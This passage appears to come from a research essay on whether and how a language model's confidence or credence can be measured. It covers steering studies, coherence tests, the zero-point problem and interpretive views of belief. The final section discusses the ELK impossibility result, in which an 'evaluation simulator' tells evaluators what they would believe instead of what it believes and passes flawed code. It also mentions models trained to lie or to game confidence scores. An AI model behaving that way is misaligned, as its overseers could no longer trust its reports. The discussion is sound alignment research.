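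These studies found that confidence and decisions vary together. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* intervened on a signal inside Gemma 3 27B, which answered multiple-choice questions and could decline to answer. Much as Miao and Ungar did, the researchers made a steering vector by contrasting two sets of 25 correct answers, one that the model had strongly preferred to declining and one that it had preferred less strongly. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model handled new questions. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

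The vector clearly controls whether the model answers. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule for using confidence. However, they measured the shift as a change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The model always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any answer. The measure of confidence therefore comes close to measuring the decision itself, and a vector for general willingness to answer would give much the same result.

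Confidence measured before the model had the option to decline is more informative. In GPT-4o, it predicted which questions the model would later decline much better than question difficulty did. The researchers also told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and it declined more often as they raised the threshold. But even with the threshold at about 46%, it declined half the time on questions where its token probability was 80%. The researchers interpret this as caution. However, they had rescaled the token probabilities to match accuracy on other questions, so the 80% may not have been the model's credence. As with Smolin and Wilder's thresholds, the behaviour could reflect either a cautious rule or a mismatch between the scale of the measured probabilities and that of the model's credence.

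The study also raises doubts that a single hidden state underlies a model's answers and decisions. Stated confidence and token probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict whether the model declined even when the other was known. Two noisy readings of one state could produce this pattern. However, probes on Gemma's activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. If both probes had detected the same single quantity, and the remaining variation was independent noise, the two measures should have correlated at about $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.58}$, or 0.48. The observed correlation was lower, which suggests that the two measures draw partly on different signals. Smolin and Wilder didn't use token probabilities, so their finding that one number is enough may hold only for answers that a model writes after reasoning.

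### Reports that cannot all be right

Some errors in reported confidence can be detected without any behaviour or labels. Suppose a model reports 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation. The reports add up to 1.2, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If the model's credences obey the rules of probability, at least one report must differ from its credence. If its credence in the claim is 0.7, the second report is 0.2 too high. If it is 0.5, the first report is 0.2 too high, and if it is 0.6, both are 0.1 too high. The two errors must add up to at least 0.2, but the reports alone don't show how large each one is.

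*Revealed Rationality* (2026) connects such tests to a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Each report can be read as the price at which the model would buy a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The model pays 0.7 and 0.5 for the two tickets, and exactly one pays out, so it loses 0.2 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that reports avoid every Dutch book exactly when they are consistent with some probability distribution.

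Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied several coherence tests to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. In one test, they added up the model's confidence in each of the different answers it gave to a factual question. On average, the total differed from 100% by 506 percentage points for stated confidence and by 413 for token probability. Confidence measured as the share of samples that give each answer passes this test automatically, because the shares always add up to 100%.

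Another test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Matta and colleagues reasoned that a model should be at least as confident in its answer once it knows who the director is. Confidence, measured by agreement among samples, was lower in 31% of cases. They count all of these as violations, but a coherent model could lose confidence too. If it wrongly believed the director was someone whose birthplace it knew, learning the real name might leave it with no idea of the answer.

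Matta and colleagues note that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method measures them inaccurately, or both. They propose attributing a violation to the beliefs when the method gives stable results across rewordings. By that rule, the 31% can't be attributed to the beliefs, because rewording a question changed agreement among samples by an average of 16 points. They still describe the violations as genuine incoherence in the model.

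Separate conversations also complicate the inference, as they did with the four-option totals in the ownership experiment. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that beliefs from different conversations frequently break the rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable belief than it looks, because a model that has just reported 0.7 for a claim can calculate 0.3 for its negation. *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing within one assigned role, since there is no obvious reason why two different forecasters played by the same model should agree.

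Developers can also train models to pass these tests. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta and colleagues) describes a training method that penalises a model for reports that allow a Dutch book. This method improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did. But a model that reported 0.5 for every claim and 0.5 for its negation would pass the negation test, whatever it believed.

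## Why calling a shift a distortion presupposes a credence

A coherence test can show that two reports don't both match a model's credence, but it can't show which one is wrong. The reports alone also can't show that a prompt moved one of them away from the credence, because they don't determine its value.

### Two reports and three unknowns

Take the claim to which a model gives 80% confidence under one wording and 60% under another. Suppose that the model has a single credence in the claim, $c$, and that each wording adds its own effect, $d_1$ or $d_2$:

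$$c + d_1 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad c + d_2 = 0.6$$

Subtracting gives $d_1 - d_2 = 0.2$, so the reports fix the difference between the two effects. They fix neither the effects themselves nor the credence, because two equations can't determine three unknowns. All of these fit:

| Credence | Effect of the first wording | Effect of the second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
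| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

If the model's credence is 0.8, only the second wording distorts the report. If it is 0.6, only the first does. If it is 0.5, both wordings inflate the report, the second by less.

More data of the same kind can't separate the credences from the effects of wording. A third wording adds one report and one more unknown effect. Asking about 500 claims gives a precise estimate of the differences between wordings, but a researcher could still add 0.05 to every credence, subtract 0.05 from every effect, and fit the reports equally well. Similarly, a surveyor who has measured only the differences in height between hills can't tell how high any of them is above sea level.

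Because credences must lie between 0 and 1, the size of a wording's effect is limited if the effect is the same for every claim. If the reports under one wording run from 0.05 to 0.95, a constant effect can't be larger than 0.05 in either direction, or some credence would fall outside the range. But an effect may not be the same for every claim, since no prompt could add 10 points to a report of 95%. If the effect instead adds a constant to the log-odds, every credence stays between 0 and 1 however large the effect is, so the range no longer limits it.

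Averaging a model's answers over many wordings is a common precaution, but the average equals the model's credence only if the effects of the wordings cancel out. They won't if, for example, nine of the ten wordings happen to elicit cautious answers.

All this assumes that the wording doesn't change the credence. If it does, there are two credences and two effects to find, and even the difference of 0.2 may not be a difference in distortion, because the model might have reported its current credence accurately both times.

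### The assumption that sets the zero point

To go further, a researcher needs an assumption that fixes the credence or the effect of at least one prompt. The methods in the previous sections do this in different ways. Some of the researchers who developed them, such as Atwell and colleagues, make no claim about internal states, so the table shows what a reader would have to assume to treat each method's reference point as the model's credence.

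| Reference point | Example | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input | Zhao and colleagues | With nothing to judge, an unbiased model finds every answer equally likely | The examples in the prompt justify a lean |
| Option order | Zheng and colleagues | Moving an option doesn't change the model's belief in it | A preference for famous names follows the option wherever it goes |
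| Neutral prompt | Ren and colleagues | Without pressure, the model says what it believes | A trained habit affects every neutral answer |
| The model's own prior and likelihoods | Atwell and colleagues | The stated prior and likelihoods match the model's credences | The prompts for those numbers have effects of their own |
| Labels | Sarfati and colleagues | The signal that best predicts correct answers is the model's belief | The model's belief is mistaken |
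| Common factor | Smolin and Wilder | The numerical report equals the hidden state on average | The request for a number inflates or deflates the report |

Changing the order of the options comes closest to solving the problem. With two options, let $b$ be the log-odds of the model's belief in the first option and $p$ its preference for the letter A. The observed log-odds of that option are $b + p$ when it is labeled A and $b - p$ when it is labeled B. Averaging the two cancels the preference and leaves $b$.

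Given the product formula, reordering the answer options identifies the letter preference. Two wordings of a question lack this symmetry, because one need not raise the report by exactly as much as the other lowers it.

But the method treats whatever stays constant across orders as belief. In the earlier two-option example, it returned a belief of 0.6, and it would have returned the same value if the credence had been 0.5 and a habit of choosing famous names had multiplied the odds by 1.5. To separate the habit from the belief, a researcher would have to vary fame while keeping the belief fixed, and would need another assumption to determine when the belief was fixed.

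### From words to propositions

Keeling and Street asked the more basic question of what would justify inferring a credence from a model's output at all. Because output probabilities are assigned to tokens, Keeling and Street looked for a "bridge principle", a rule for converting those probabilities into credences in propositions. They rejected three candidates.

An example with invented numbers shows how the candidates differ. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and gives 58% probability to "Yes", 12% to other affirmative words, 14% to "No" and its equivalents, 12% to "probably", and 4% to irrelevant words.

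The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.58. It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim just as well. The additive principle adds the probabilities of all the affirmative words, which gives 0.70. But models also give some probability to words like "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of affirming and denying don't add up to 1. The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the combined total for affirming and denying, which gives 0.70/0.84, or 0.83.

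Keeling and Street reject this principle too, because it discards "probably". That word expresses an attitude to the claim as much as "Yes" does, so there is no principled reason to leave it out. There is also no obvious way to include it, because the probability of the word and the confidence it expresses are on different scales. A researcher could count "probably" as seven tenths of a "Yes" and get 0.82, but that weight would be another assumption.

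Paraphrase would be a problem even with a perfect formula. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask the same thing but can produce different probabilities. A bridge principle that uses only one wording favours it arbitrarily, and Keeling and Street don't see what a principle covering all equivalent questions would look like. They note that combining answers across paraphrases might help, but someone would first have to explain why the combination should reveal a credence. In the equations above, the problem is choosing between $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 0$ when the two wordings mean the same thing.

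*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum post by two philosophers, extends the point to every prompt. Anything a prompt includes or omits can influence the answer, so prompting alone offers "no way to step outside of the language game". The post adds that experiments on people have the same weakness. Economists have suggested that when two descriptions of the same options lead to different decisions, participants are drawing reasonable conclusions from the experimenter's choice of description.

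### Temperature as a distorting factor

Keeling and Street themselves call one influence on a model's answers a "distorting factor". This is temperature, which works by dividing the model's raw score $x_k$ for each token before the scores become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 80% at temperature $T = 1$, the same scores produce 94% at $T = 0.5$ and 67% at $T = 2$. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, as many systems do, can also make a model look more consistent.

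Keeling and Street call this a distortion because a model's credences, if it has any, are presumably encoded in its weights. The user's setting doesn't change the weights, so on this assumption the difference between 94% and 67% can't be a change of credence. This doesn't show which setting is free of distortion. They suggest the value used in training, typically 1, together with sampling from the full set of tokens, because training adjusted the model's predictions under those conditions. They add that this would remove the distortion but give no positive reason to think the remaining frequencies track a credence.

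The assumption is reasonable for temperature, which acts after the network has finished its calculation, but it is less helpful for prompts. The weights are the same under every prompt, so if they alone determined a model's credences, even a prompt containing new evidence could not change those credences. It makes more sense to say that the weights determine how credences depend on the context.

Smolin and Wilder draw a similar distinction between a model and an *instance*, which is the model together with the text in its context. Predicting some answers from others generally worked better when all the answers followed the same written reasoning, but it often still worked to some extent when the reasoning differed. Instances of one model therefore seem to have similar but not identical beliefs. A researcher who calls a difference between two instances a distortion has assumed that the instances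 should agree.

### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The reasoning so far looks circular. We need to know the model's credence to identify a distortion, but we need an undistorted report to find the credence. Scientists once had a similar problem with physical temperature. They needed to know the true temperature to check whether a thermometer was accurate, but they could only measure it with a thermometer.

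The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang studied how they got out of it. *Constructive Axiomatics in Spacetime Physics Part II* (2022) quotes his phrase for the process, a "self-improving spiral of quantification". It began with sensations of hot and cold, then moved to thermoscopes, which can show that one thing is hotter than another but have no numerical scale, and finally to numerical thermometers. The later instruments could correct the earlier standard. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope shows that the water hasn't changed.

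Scientists also found a zero point that wasn't a convention. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, but the laws of thermodynamics take their simple form only on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) calls this the "ultimate validation" of the Kelvin scale. The paper stresses that this validation came from repeatedly improving theory and instruments together, and that it never amounted to certainty.

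For a *realist* about model credences, who holds that they exist whether or not anyone can measure them, this is an encouraging precedent. Researchers could start with rough rankings of which claims a model is surer of, then look for the numerical scale on which a simple theory works. Decision theory, which says how choices should depend on credences, could serve as that theory, as thermodynamics did for temperature. If its rules predict a model's choices across bets, error penalties and instructed thresholds on one scale, but need a separate correction for each on another, that is a good reason to prefer the first scale. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model came close to this with its numerical reports as the scale, but their weaker models didn't.

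The analogy with thermometers has limits. A small thermometer barely changes the temperature of a bath, whereas a prompt is part of what the model bases its answer on. Air and mercury thermometers go wrong for different reasons, so their agreement is good evidence that they are accurate. A model's reports and bets come from the same network and can share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

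One could reply that a hidden number with no influence on what the model says or does wouldn't count as its credence. Smolin and Wilder are sympathetic to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has the belief predicts its actions well enough. On this view the circle is much less of a problem, because there is no fact about the model's credence beyond what best predicts its actions. However, actions depend on values as well as beliefs. A model that gives more weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis than its instructions specify will order tests just as a model with a higher credence would, so we need something other than their choices to tell the two apart.

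### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the network. (They also wrote the forum post on lie detectors.) The usual ways of getting people to reveal their beliefs don't carry over to models, they argue. An economist can encourage honest reports by paying a person according to the Brier score, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit every activation. Herrmann and Levinstein say that an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements:

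- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things that the model ought to know.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and the probability rules, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing output. If the model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, and then recommends a newspaper after researchers reverse its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", that is evidence of use.

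Herrmann and Levinstein combine the requirements because each is too weak alone. Some earlier probes, trained only for accuracy, were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to verify" can also give consistent answers.

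The accuracy requirement partly links the two meanings of bias. The reason for it is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. It also resembles the *principle of charity* in philosophy, which says that an interpreter can work out what a speaker believes only by assuming that the speaker is right about most obvious matters. If a capable model believes anything, it believes that Paris is in France, so its credence in that should be close to 1. Suppose that one prompt produces an average report of 0.98 for such claims and another produces 0.80. The second prompt then lowers the report by nearly 0.2 relative to the credence, and the researcher has found this by using correct answers. Researchers could detect inflated reports in the same way by using obvious falsehoods.

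This gives a zero point only for easy claims. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict the requirement to settled questions partly so that models can have false beliefs about other questions, which they hope researchers will eventually be able to detect. To extend the result to a hard question, a researcher would have to assume that the prompt has the same effect on hard questions as on easy ones. Without that assumption, the two kinds of bias can differ on hard questions, where confidence scores are most useful.

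Coherence also doesn't settle the exact numbers. Suppose a model's credences in three competing answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring them and rescaling to add up to 1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Both sets obey the probability rules, and the same method works for any set of possibilities, however large. If researchers chose the set closer to the correct answers, they could never attribute the more extreme credences to an overconfident model, because they would always choose the better calibrated numbers. The use requirement might decide between the two sets, but only if someone could show which numbers the model's decisions depend on.

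In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested a range of models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results make it more plausible that large models have something like beliefs, but moderate coherence is a weak basis for saying that a credence is 0.6 rather than 0.7.

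### Reports as commitments

On a *deflationary* view, a report is a commitment that a model makes in its output, with no hidden state behind it for the report to match or misstate. Researchers can still check whether a model's commitments agree with one another, with the evidence and with the facts, which covers most of what they already do. They could also agree on a standard prompt as the zero point for measuring shifts. This zero point would be a convention, but measurements from it would still be meaningful, just as altitudes measured from sea level are.

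Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a definition that could serve as the convention. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent and of all those that dissent, and calculate

$$\text{credence}(p) = \frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent} + \text{dissent}}$$

This is essentially the normalised principle that Keeling and Street reject, and for the invented numbers above it gives 0.83. But Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because, if hedges helped to determine a model's credence, nobody could independently ask whether its hedges matched its credence. They aren't deflationists. They grant that models have states that represent the world, and argue that training for truthfulness can turn some of those states into beliefs. Still, a deflationist could adopt their formula unchanged.

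The deflationary view can't account for lying. Keeling and Street point out that researchers who measure confidence often say they want models to be honest about their internal states, and they can't learn whether a model is honest from a convention about prompts. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for models that have learned to lie. If such a model answered "No" to the standard question but acted on "Yes" everywhere else, its credence in "Yes" would be low by definition.

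*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that if a model meets a modest definition of belief, based on what a belief does, then the model has a real mental state, though a simpler one than a person's. If so, deflationists can't conclude that no mental state underlies the model's reports just because the definition is undemanding. But this argument supports only the existence of a belief and doesn't establish how strong the belief is, so we would still lack the zero point from which to measure a distortion.

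### No single credence

Perhaps a model has states that influence its reports, but no single number that counts as its credence. There would then be no fact about which report was accurate, and so no definite credence for a shift to distort. Several findings fit this *indeterminate* view, including the weak agreement between stated confidence and token probability and the large effects of harmless changes in wording. The view wouldn't make models especially strange. In Jessica's satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker criticized for using the word "beliefs" replies that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask for them.

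An indeterminate credence could still be a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8. In that case, neither of the two reports in the opening example would be distorted, but a report of 0.95 would overstate the credence by at least 0.15.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) attach several sets of small, trainable add-ons to one model and record the lowest and highest probability that the resulting versions give each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above every rival's highest. If answer A ranges from 0.55 to 0.70 and B from 0.20 to 0.40, the system answers A. If B's range reaches 0.60, it returns both. This is a sensible way to reduce confident mistakes, but the range measures disagreement among slightly different versions of a model, which isn't necessarily indecision within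 any of them.

If a model's credence is treated as a range, a researcher still has to find the ends of that range. If the researcher takes the lowest and highest reports over many prompts, the result depends on which prompts are included. A prompt telling the model to be very cautious might produce a report of 0.2, which the researcher would probably exclude as a distortion. That decision again requires an assumption about the model's credence, now about both ends of a range instead of a single number.

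The indeterminate view is also more plausible for small models than for strong ones. Small models' reports and decisions are often barely related. But for the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one number per case was enough to predict the answers well, which is hard to explain if there is no stable quantity.

### What the impossibility result proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. It proves that a certain kind of training can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This result might seem to show that nobody can find out what a model believes.

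In this framework, a *causal influence diagram* describes the world. It is a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for the system's decisions and its reward. A second diagram represents the system's own picture of the world. An answer is honest if it names the value that the system finds most probable, given this second diagram and what it has observed.

In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training. An honest system would say what it believes about the code, while an "evaluation simulator" would say what the engineer would believe. Both give the same answers and earn the same reward. After training, both are given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system calls the code incorrect, while the simulator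 calls it correct.

The proof generalises this example. It assumes that the training procedure does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, and that the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training. The procedure may then produce a simulator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, repeating them earns more reward than honesty does, so every system that performs optimally is a simulator.

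The theorem concerns ways of training a system and takes the system's beliefs as given, in the form of the second diagram, so it doesn't show that credences are impossible to measure. The zero-point argument is about how anyone could know what those beliefs are. The theorem also shows only that dishonesty *may* result when the evaluator is perfect in training, and it doesn't rule out procedures that use a system's internal activations as well as its behaviour.

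Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't deal with degrees of confidence either. It counts an answer as honest if it is the system's best guess. A system with a credence of 0.6 in sunshine and one with a credence of 0.8 should both answer "sunny", so the definition can't be used to identify either report in the opening example as a distortion. They say that other research already covers rewards for reporting whole probability distributions, and that their own problem is to make honesty carry over to situations where answers aren't rewarded.

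The form of the argument does carry over. Two systems can behave identically wherever anyone has checked and still differ in whether their statements match their beliefs. If developers train a model's stated confidence to match labelled answers, good results on similar questions could come from a model that reports its credence or from one that has learned which numbers score well.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, honest and true answers coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information. Like the accuracy requirement, this result makes belief match correctness only for best guesses. A system just capable enough to guess right every time might have a credence of 0.6 in each answer. If it reported 60%, it would be honest, but its confidence would be 40 points below its accuracy.
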